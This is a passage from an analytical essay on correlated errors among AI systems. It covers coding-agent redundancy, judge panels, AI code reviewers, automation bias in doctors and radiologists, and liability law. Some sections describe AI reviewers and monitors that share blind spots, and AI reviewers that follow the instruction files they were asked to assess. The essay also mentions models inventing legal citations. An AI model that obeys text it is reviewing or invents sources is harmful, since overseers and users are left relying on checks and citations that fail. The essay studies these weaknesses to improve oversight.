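where m is the average chance of failure and v is the variance of that chance from one input to another. In the example, both terms are 0.01. Since a variance can't be negative, programs written in the same way can at best match independence, and they do worse whenever some inputs are harder than others. Keeping the authors apart doesn't help, because the difficulty is in the task.

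Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later pointed out that groups using different methods may find different inputs hard, which could make their programs less likely to fail together. In the example, suppose that a second group's programs fail only on the first input. A program from one group would then never fail at the same time as a program from the other, which is better than if their failures were independent. For AI, this benefit depends on whether different models tend to fail on different inputs.

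### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and gave the agents the original specification. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases.

The agents' programs did not fail independently either. At least two of them failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with an expected 115.36 if their failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For points that lie almost in a line, that circle can be far too big. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5,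 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

Ron and colleagues then tried every possible vote of three programs:

| | One program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Average failures per million tests | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Number with no failures | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

People who think AI defeats redundancy can cite the finding that failures coincided almost four times as often as they would have by chance, even between programs written in different languages by different companies' models. Optimists can reply that voting still removed two thirds of the failures and that agents can write the extra versions cheaply. Ron and colleagues take the optimistic view and recommend the method.

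The average improvement doesn't show which mistakes voting corrected. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail the same 419 tests and two others share 10 failures. Any trio with at least two of the 18 fails all 419 tests, so voting doesn't reduce the shared mistake for those trios. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures per program. The other two programs in a trio always outvote it, which explains about 85% of the improvement. Voting was therefore excellent protection against mistakes that only one program made, but much weaker protection against the mistake that 18 programs shared.

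Voting cut failures by about 94% for the students' programs and 66% for the agents'. The students' programs look worse when counting tests that more than one program failed, with ten times the expected number, compared with four times for the agents'. But that count treats a test that 18 programs fail the same as one that two fail, so it understates the effect of a large group sharing a fault. The comparison is some evidence that AI errors are more alike than human ones, but it comes from a single problem. The specification had also been public for decades, so the models may have seen discussions of it in training.

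### More problems, smaller gains

In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reported a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 competition problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest.

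To separate the benefit of voting from the quality of the programs, they divided the improvement from voting by the improvement they would have seen if the programs had failed independently. Suppose that one program is fully correct 88% of the time, a vote of three independent programs would be correct 93% of the time, and the actual vote is correct 90% of the time. Voting has achieved two of the five possible percentage points of improvement, a ratio of 0.4.

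The actual average was 0.43 for votes of three and 0.44 for votes of five. How the programs differed made some difference:

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of instruction | 0.44 | 0.44 |

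Changing the model helped most. Asking one model to be unconventional made little difference, which suggests that organisations will gain little from rewording a question to get a second opinion. The choice of models also mattered, and the best pair reached 0.59 in votes of three.

Even so, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was fully correct 98% of the time, compared with 97% for its best pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. A second opinion is therefore least useful on these unusual cases, where an organisation might particularly want one.

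When Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 of the faulty programs, they found that programs failing different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Comparing which tests two programs fail can therefore make their reasoning look more different than it is.

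The 0.43 figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. The independent benchmark treats all tests of a given kind as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that even unrelated programs would fall short of it. Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Panels of judges

Companies also use panels of AI models to grade other models' answers. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average error correlation of 0.391, so its nine members were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. If the judges had erred independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

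Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 within companies and 0.39 across them, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the models came from different companies. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or inferring statistically which ones to trust, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's worth to that of 1.94 independent judges.

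Agreement among the judges was still informative. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% when at least one dissented. A manager could reasonably have a person review the disputed cases first. But the 9% error rate on unanimous answers is hundreds of times what it would be if the judges erred independently, so nobody should treat those answers as settled.

The same paper estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the AI panels. That comparison favours people, because the right answer in the test is the majority view of 100 human annotators. Any reading that the models share but most annotators reject therefore counts as a shared error.

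Results were similar on a test whose questions and answers legal experts had checked. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

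This last figure is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively have the knowledge but voting can't extract it. If 15 people who knew no law each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A correct answer somewhere in the group is of little use unless something other than the vote can identify it.

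The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten percentage points above their average, so an organisation that picked a model at random would usually have done better with the vote. The vote scored below the best model partly because the weakest models, which scored below 0.6, counted as much as the strongest. An organisation that has tested the models on questions with known answers can use the best one. In a field where nobody has run such a test, a vote is a reasonable hedge.

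Nearly every model failed some other questions because it lacked the relevant legal source. Two concerned a government resolution that the researchers had not included in the prompt, and another concerned a recent court ruling that the models probably never saw in training. Access to a law library would have solved this problem, but adding a sixteenth model would not have.

### One model reviewing another's code

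Review, like voting, is a form of redundancy. Software companies use AI reviewers to accept or reject finished code because AI agents write code faster than people can read it.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) on 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed an ordinary set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and effort level.

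A reviewer like this still improves the code a company accepts. If one change in six is wrong, a review by Opus at medium effort raises the share of correct changes among those accepted from 83% to 91%. A second reviewer adds less. Of the 55 wrong changes, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of these were the same. If their catches had been independent, about 14 would have overlapped (29 × 27 / 55), and Haiku would have added about 13 catches to Opus's 29 instead of five. These models all come from one company, so reviewers from different companies might overlap less.

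Some of the missed errors may not have been errors. An AI coder judged that in 32 of the 55 cases, the original request didn't require what the stricter test checked. Opus at medium effort still accepted nine of the other 23. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, 111 had described the defect in their comments. A clearer rule about what to reject might help in those cases, but it wouldn't help a reviewer that can't detect the defect. Shen and colleagues conclude that AI review should complement tests, not replace them.

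### Choosing a different checker

If models share many but not all of their errors, an organisation can look for a checker whose errors overlap least with those of the model it already uses. According to a calculation in the nine-judge study, halving the average correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges instead of 2.2.

The most accurate model may not be the best checker. Suppose a hospital's main model made 100 mistakes on old cases with known outcomes. One candidate checker is right on 92% of all the cases but catches only 40 of those mistakes. Another is right on 88% and catches 60. The second makes more mistakes overall, but if it can only raise alarms, its mistakes take up staff time without directly harming patients. A hospital that chose by brand or overall accuracy would probably pick the worse checker.

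This method depends on old cases being a good guide to new ones. Developers also replace their models often, so a pair that complemented each other in March may not in September.

### Checking against something outside the model

A reviewer that sees only the finished code has to guess what the code was for. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that this makes AI review circular, and that adding a second model, even one from another company, reduces the correlation between errors but leaves the review circular. To eliminate the circularity, Zietsman proposes an executable specification, a set of examples with required results that a computer can run against the code.

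Zietsman planted bugs in short programs to test this. Claude found five textbook bugs every time. Bugs that broke a specialist convention were harder to find. One program accepted an American medical code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, as the patient's main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. Four AI tools each reviewed it five times, and none of the 20 reviews found the bug. In another program, Zietsman swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude defended the swapped figures as the correct rule in all five reviews, while Gemini caught the swap every time. The executable specifications caught every bug.

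Zietsman admits that the specifications had an unfair advantage because their author already knew where the bugs were. The experiments are also very small. The medical example still shows a difference between the two kinds of check, because a test that rejects any injury-cause code in the main position works whether or not any model has learned the rule.

Tests can miss shared errors too. All 48 programs in the 2026 repetition, including the 18 that later failed together, had passed 200 random trial cases. A fault that affects 419 cases in a million has only about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random cases. A single test with three points almost in a line could have exposed the shared mistake, but somebody would have had to think of it. If the same model writes the program and the tests, it may well overlook the same case in both.

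A specification can also become a shared source of error. Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' failures to an ambiguous passage about angles, and in the study by Shen and colleagues the stricter tests may have required more than the request did. Organisations that check their models against the same faulty rule will all approve the same wrong answer. But people can read a written rule and argue about it, which is much harder to do with a model's training.

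### The limits of retraining

Developers can also train a different checker. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study whether a developer with one dataset can produce several models that seldom all fail on the same case. They find that this depends on why the models fail.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose a group of patients makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population. A dataset of 1,000 people chosen at random has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it includes nobody, every model trained on it will lack evidence about those patients, no matter how often a developer retrains. Five separate datasets of the same size would all miss the group only 0.7% of the time.

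Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this in the worst case. To reduce the chance that every model fails on a given case to γ, a developer may need to multiply the amount of data by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). This factor grows slowly, so going from a 1% chance of joint failure to a 0.01% chance only doubles it. But the extra data has to be new, since a copy of the old data has the same gaps.

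Other errors come from luck in training, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. Retraining with fresh randomness can help with these. Let q be the chance that a single trained model gets a particular case wrong, and let ρ be the chance that changing the dataset, but not the random choices, changes the answer. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset, the chance that k retrained models all get the case wrong is at most

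(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, all five models would fail together at most 0.24% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. When ρ is small, the answer hardly depends on which data the developer collected, so nearly all of the remaining error is due to chance. But methods that guarantee a small ρ need a great deal of data, and the paper recommends splitting the data between the models in most cases. Under its assumptions, two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on all the data and used twice.

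These theorems cover systems that sort cases into two classes, and the paper leaves models built on a shared pretrained component to future work. Organisations that adapt a general-purpose model usually share such a component, and companies that train these models from scratch use much of the same public text. The distinction between errors caused by missing data and errors caused by chance is still useful. Asking a model the same question again can correct a random error, but if the model never learned about a drug, the answer has to come from another source. A hospital might therefore do better to build a simple dose checker from its own prescribing records than to buy a second general-purpose model, because those records include patients whom neither developer's data covered.

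## Can people and AI systems catch each other's errors?

AI models share many blind spots, so an organisation that wants a more independent check on a model might use a person. Models don't get tired or distracted as people do, but they can get things wrong that any experienced colleague would know. If the two fail for such different reasons, each should catch many of the other's mistakes.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety. The LabSafety Bench paper had concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy in laboratories, partly because they identified fewer than 70% of the hazards in its test. Radpour objects that this conclusion assumes the model works alone. Suppose a researcher notices 80% of hazards and a model notices 70%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 6% of hazards (20% of 30%), compared with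 20% for the researcher alone. For a tired researcher on a night shift who notices only half the hazards, the same model cuts the misses from 50% to 15%.

These figures are illustrative, and they assume that the researcher acts on every warning and looks just as carefully as before. Radpour accepts that people sometimes defer to AI, which makes their misses correlated, and calls this the most dangerous case. In the example, the model overlooks 30% of hazards, and even with some deference the pair does better than the researcher alone if the researcher catches more than a third of those.

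### What each side finds

Scientific journals offer a good test, because several reviewers criticise the same paper separately. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models that had read the same manuscripts. The scientists, who spent 469 hours on this, also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper:

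| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewers was statistically significant.

About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. The models often read the papers' computer code, which one scientist admitted rarely doing because it takes so long. Their mistakes were also of a kind a specialist could spot. The models asked for things that the field doesn't expect, or said that a paper had left out something it contained. Claude, for example, criticised an air pollution study for ignoring a known bias, although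 the paper described a procedure for correcting it.

A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's points, and another human raised 26%. A journal that replaced one of its three human reviewers with a model would therefore lose little variety. Replacing all three would lose more, since the three models together raised only 46% of a human reviewer's points and often repeated one another. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, 21% of the pairs from two models matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. The models' shorter lists, about four points each compared with about nine for people, would by themselves roughly double the models' rate of matching pairs, but they don't explain the full sevenfold difference.

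The comparison has other limits. Kim and colleagues allowed the models at most five points per paper, which may have raised the average quality of those points, and the scientists knew which reviews came from AI. All the papers were eventually published, so the results don't show whether people or AI systems are better at stopping a paper that shouldn't be published.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of software, is much less encouraging. It looked at instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run. No automatic test can show whether such an instruction is necessary. The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about 446 proposed changes, checked that the concerns were valid, and then had three AI tools review the same changes with access to the whole project.

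The best tool found 3.9% of the concerns, the worst found 1.3%, and all three together found 6.9%. The best results, 5% to 7%, were for claims a reviewer can check, such as an outdated fact or a command that won't run. For questions of judgment, such as whether a rule should exist at all, no tool found more than 2.2%. One possible reason, specific to these files, is that an AI reviewer may load the file as its own instructions. In several cases, the tools followed the rules they were supposed to assess.

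The tools may still have been useful despite their low match with human reviewers. In the journal study, people raised only about a quarter of one another's points, and Yang and colleagues didn't test how many of the human reviewers' concerns a second person would have raised. They also ran each tool only once and gave no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers had missed. They cite a benchmark on ordinary code in which single tools found 20% to 32% of the expected concerns. Their result is good evidence that people notice things in instruction files that AI reviewers overlook, but it can't show whether AI reviewers also notice things that people overlook.

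### When people accept the wrong answer

In both of those studies, the people and the models worked separately. In workplaces, people often see the model's answer first, and automation bias can then lead them to accept its mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

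The doctors with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with the flawed set also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. Both differences are averages over all six cases, but only three cases contained errors. If the flawed set did no harm in the other three, the loss in reasoning score on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Nobody had to use the suggestions, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

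An experiment with mammograms found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 images beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
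|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In Radpour's example, the researcher has to catch more than a third of the hazards that the model misses. Only the very experienced radiologists did that well when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The tasks differ, though, because a wrong suggestion probably misleads people more than no suggestion does. This favours Radpour's recommendation to use AI as an extra check on work that a person is already doing.

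People also defer to AI on problems that need no expertise, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people reasoning puzzles and let some consult a chatbot programmed to be either right or confidently wrong. Compared with people working alone, those with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). On those figures, a chatbot improves average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. An organisation could therefore see its results improve while its staff became worse at catching the model's errors.

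In a later experiment with 450 people, participants rejected 42% of wrong advice when they received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback, up from 20% without them, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. But few jobs offer feedback that fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

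In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin calls a person who defers in this way "a single point of failure disguised as a dual-verification system". Htin suggests adding deliberate friction. For instance, a judge might have to write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score, then explain any difference between the two. This would record the judge's opinion before the model could influence it, but the judge could still abandon that opinion.

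Medical trials suggest that the order of work is only part of the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Evidence on explanations is mixed. In an earlier experiment that *AI Consilium* cites, visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased advice. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw only its standard answer. Written reasoning may give a specialist more to check than a highlighted patch on an image does.

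### More work than people can read

Even a sceptical reviewer needs time to catch errors. A programmer who spends five hours a week reviewing ten changes to a program can give each one half an hour. If AI agents raise the number to fifty, that falls to six minutes.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses blog posts and Reddit threads by software developers to build a theory of how AI affects code review. In this theory, reviewers skim when they are under pressure. AI-written code also tends to look tidy, which makes them less suspicious, and there may be no human author who can explain why it works as it does. The theory includes a feedback loop in which people who review superficially and write less code themselves learn less from both, so they become worse reviewers. The loss might go unnoticed while the model is usually right. The paper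 presents these as claims for others to test. Its sources are developers' opinions, some of which AI may have written, and it doesn't measure anyone's skill.

Their data on public software projects show that neglect isn't inevitable. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 that had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. However, in 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as independent. The figures also don't show how carefully anyone read the code.

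### Should people still review code?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that requiring people to review agent-written code offers "no genuine assurance". Agents can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with errors that are hard to spot by reading. People approve it because it looks right and passes its tests, and checking it properly would take too long. Agents can also write code faster than people can read it, so keeping human review would create a queue without making the software safer. Monperrus proposes having another agent review most changes. People would step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. High-risk changes, new designs and regulated code would still need human approval.

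This position paper reports no new experiment. It claims that people rubber-stamp agent-written code, citing an article from 2015, long before such agents existed. The experiments on automation bias make the claim plausible, but they also show that expertise and incentives change how often people object.

AI review can be poor too. In the study by Shen and colleagues, AI reviewers let many wrong changes through. Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing model may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree, with specialised models for security. But in the experiment that Monperrus also worked on, programs by different AI agents tended to fail on the same tests. If the reviewing agents share a blind spot, they may not register any uncertainty either, so nobody would call in a person.

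I think Agarwal and colleagues give the best reply. They argue that much depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the job, so AI does not determine whether human review works.

A team can let automated checks handle routine changes so that its experts have time to study the few that could do serious damage. Careful review also means that somebody understands the code well enough to repair it when the agents fail. Monperrus accepts much of this for high-risk work, so the practical disagreement is mostly about who decides which changes are routine. A team could plant errors in the changes it calls routine to test whether people or AI reviewers catch more of them.

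### Does a shared assistant make people err alike?

If people tend to accept a model's mistakes, then people who use the same model should start making the same mistakes as one another. The mammogram experiment gives an idea of the possible size. Suppose two inexperienced radiologists in different hospitals see the same suggestions, which are wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. With the experiment's figures rounded:

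| Suggestion | Share of cases | Each radiologist wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 20% | 4% |
| Wrong | 30% | 80% | 64% |
| All cases | 100% | 38% | 22% |

Two people who are each wrong on 38% of cases would both be wrong on about 14% if their errors were independent. Sharing an assistant raises that to 22%, a correlation of about 0.32 between their errors, even though the two never meet.

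*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, in which Spiro found that three models made very similar forecasting errors, also looked for this effect outside the laboratory. It used 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023.

The crowd's forecasts did tend to move towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). But both could simply have been closer to the truth, so Spiro separated the two influences:

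change in forecast = a + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (model's forecast − earlier forecast)

Here b₁ measures movement towards what happened, and b₂ measures further movement towards the models. The estimate of b₂ was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By this estimate, if the models' forecast was 20 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved about half a point towards it beyond what the outcome explained. The forecasts also did not become less varied.

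The study could easily have missed a small effect, since a study of this size would detect a true b₂ of 0.023 only 23% of the time. The timing is a bigger weakness. The second forecast could come as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, before Spiro's comparison models, such as GPT-4o, existed. Forecasters who copied ChatGPT in early 2023 would have picked up an older model's errors.

Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. The site combines forecasts by taking the median, which would barely move if a few people copied a chatbot. Spiro suggests repeating the test with less expert forecasters and randomly giving only some of them AI assistance. It would also help to vary how they receive the advice. The radiologists saw a suggestion beside every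 image, whereas the forecasters had to ask for one, and an assistant built into a hospital's or an insurer's software is more like what the radiologists used.

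## Do sanctions and insurance still work when one error is repeated everywhere?

Second checkers, whether people or AI models, miss some shared errors. Institutions also try to prevent mistakes by making carelessness expensive. The pharmacy company in Cathy Horton's case had to pay £1.43 million because its pharmacist did not ask one question, and that payment gave every other pharmacy a reason to ask it. Penalties can reduce an AI model's errors only by influencing the people who build or use it.

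### What a penalty has to cost

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that what deters people is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. Steven Shavell and others later worked out what this implies for accidents. If an error does harm h, and victims trace it to whoever was careless with probability p, the penalty that makes a firm take the full harm into account is

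h / p

Suppose each error does £200 of harm and victims trace 1 in 100 errors to the firm. A £200 penalty then costs the firm an average of £2 per error, so it has no reason to spend £3 on preventing one. The penalty would have to be £20,000 for the average to match the harm. Ordinary damages compensate only the people who sue, so they total less than the harm done whenever most victims never find out whom to blame.

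A shared error can shrink that shortfall. If 1,000 unconnected careless acts each hurt one person, and each victim has a 1% chance of tracing the cause, about ten will trace it. If one defect in one model hurts all 1,000 people, the chance that at least one of them traces it is above 99.99% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), and the other 999 can learn from that person's case whom to sue. If they can sue together, £200 each is enough. Because one developer controls every copy, a single lawsuit can cover everyone, just as a single repair can.

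This only helps people who know that something went wrong. Horton knew she was ill, but an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring model may never suspect an error. Hearing about someone else's lawsuit wouldn't prove that the same defect had affected them.

### When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

Shavell also described the judgment-proof problem. A firm worth £300 million that might cause £1 billion of harm can lose only £300 million, so it takes care as if the harm were £300 million.

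Correlation can create this problem where there was none. Suppose a developer is worth £300 million and has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance every year of losing £1 million because of its model. If the losses are independent, they total about £10 million a year, which the developer can pay. If all the customers suffer the loss in the same year or not at all, the average is still £10 million a year, but the losses come together, as £1 billion about once a century. The developer would then pay £300 million and go bankrupt, so its expected bill is only £3 million a year. This leaves it with less than a third of the incentive to prevent errors that are as common as before.

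The type of liability matters too. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Shavell showed that negligence can work better when firms can't pay in full. Suppose the same developer can choose between three levels of care. The last three columns include the cost of the care itself:

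| Care | Cost of care | Chance of £1 billion harm | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to developer, strict liability | Expected cost to developer, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 10% | £100m | £30m | £30m |
| Some | £10m | 5% | £60m | £25m | £25m |
| Full | £22m | 2% | £42m | £28m | £22m |

Full care is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer stops at some care, because full care would cost another £12 million and save it only £9 million in expected payments. Under negligence, it takes full care because doing so frees it from all liability. Negligence would lose this advantage if full care cost £26 million. Full care would still be best for society, but the developer would stop at some care under either rule.

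The largest AI companies could pay £1 billion. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that together they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new systems. The judgment-proof problem, where a company can't pay the damages it owes, is more likely to affect a small company that adapts somebody else's model and sells it to, for example, every hospital pharmacy in a country.

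### Users or developers

Negligence law holds people liable for harm they could have avoided by taking reasonable care. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) doubts that this test still works for people who rely on AI recommendations. These tools are useful because they find patterns that people can't see, so a doctor may be unable to tell an inspired recommendation from a mistaken one. A court would then find that the doctor acted reasonably, and the patient would get nothing. Selbst worries that AI could reduce the total number of injuries but leave the remaining victims without compensation.

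Courts have usually adapted as people learned what careful use of a new technology looks like. Selbst thinks AI may be different because developers keep so much secret and change their products so fast. He recommends laws that require AI systems to be more transparent. He is also wary of simply moving the blame to manufacturers, since professionals could then shed their duty of care by buying a more advanced computer.

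Ramakrishnan focuses on developers and defends negligence liability, with reservations. Strict liability would make a developer pay for all the harm from a model even though much of the benefit goes to other people, which could discourage useful models. Negligence lets a court weigh those benefits. But negligence is hard to prove for a patient who can't inspect how a company trained its model, so Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine". If a model did something that plainly violated legitimate expectations of safety, or that would closely resemble a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong.

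The same article argues that any liability rule has a serious drawback: it can discourage a developer from investigating its model's defects, because the investigation creates evidence for people who might sue. This could be very harmful when an error is shared, since the developer may be the only one able to connect a complaint in Leeds with one in Lyon. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be combined with rules that apply before anyone is hurt, which some US states have begun to write, and with outsiders who check what developers investigate.

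Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, is more confident in existing law, which has already adapted to factories, cars and the internet. Employers pay for the mistakes their employees make at work, and Lior would similarly make whoever was best able to supervise and guide an AI system pay for its mistakes. That might be the developer at first and, as these systems spread, more often the organisation using them. If several companies shared control, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, which helps when one is bankrupt. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity.

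Lior also suggests that when victims can't prove whose model hurt them, each developer could pay according to its share of the market. In *Sindell*, a California court allowed this for women whose mothers had taken the pregnancy drug DES, who often couldn't find out which company had made the pills. If three AI developers had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they would pay £50,000, £30,000 and £20,000 towards a £100,000 claim. Courts have been reluctant to use this method for anything except DES. A developer that had already corrected the error would also have to pay for its rivals' mistakes unless it could prove that its own model was not to blame.

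Courts would still have to decide how good an AI system needs to be. Comparing it with careful people sets too low a standard where AI does better than people, and there may be too few similar systems to compare it with other AI. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes combining the two comparisons, so that an AI system would be negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same thing.

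Suppose human drivers cause 4 accidents per million miles and AI cars cause 2. When AI cars drive 10% of the miles, the combined rate is 3.8, and when they drive 90%, it is 2.2. If the combined rate is the standard, a car that causes 3 accidents per million miles would pass at first and fail later, so the standard becomes stricter as AI improves.

Monoculture weakens this standard. If one model did all the work of a certain kind, the combined rate would be that model's own rate, so the model could never exceed it. The standard also ignores when injuries happen. A system that causes ten accidents every year has the same rate as one that causes 1,000 on a single day each century, but the second could overwhelm every hospital nearby.

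Sharma, another legal scholar, would hold individual engineers accountable as well. Anyone building commercial AI products would need a licence. Engineers would agree on technical and ethical standards for each field, and professional tribunals could discipline those who fell short. Sharma's main example is the rush of AI tools for COVID-19 in 2020, some of which went from design to use within four weeks. Reviewers found basic mistakes in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none of them ready for use with patients.

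One advantage of licensing over damages is that an engineer who could never pay £1 billion can still fear losing a career. Another is that it deters the people whose work can introduce the defect. But many people build a large model, and it may be hard to tell whose carelessness caused a particular error. Sharma cites the legal scholar Bryan Choi, who doubts that AI engineering has enough agreed standards for courts to hold engineers to one. Sharma replies that a field develops such standards by becoming a profession. Agreed standards could also lead to a shared error, if every licensed engineer relied on the same inadequate test.

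### Fines for invented cases

Courts have spent three years penalising users for one widespread AI error. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, and lawyers have cited them in court filings. The invented cases differ between filings, so this is a shared defect more than a single repeated answer. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief citing nine nonexistent cases. The decision got national attention. Anyone can look up a case before citing it, so if penalties for users work against any widespread AI error, they should work against this one.

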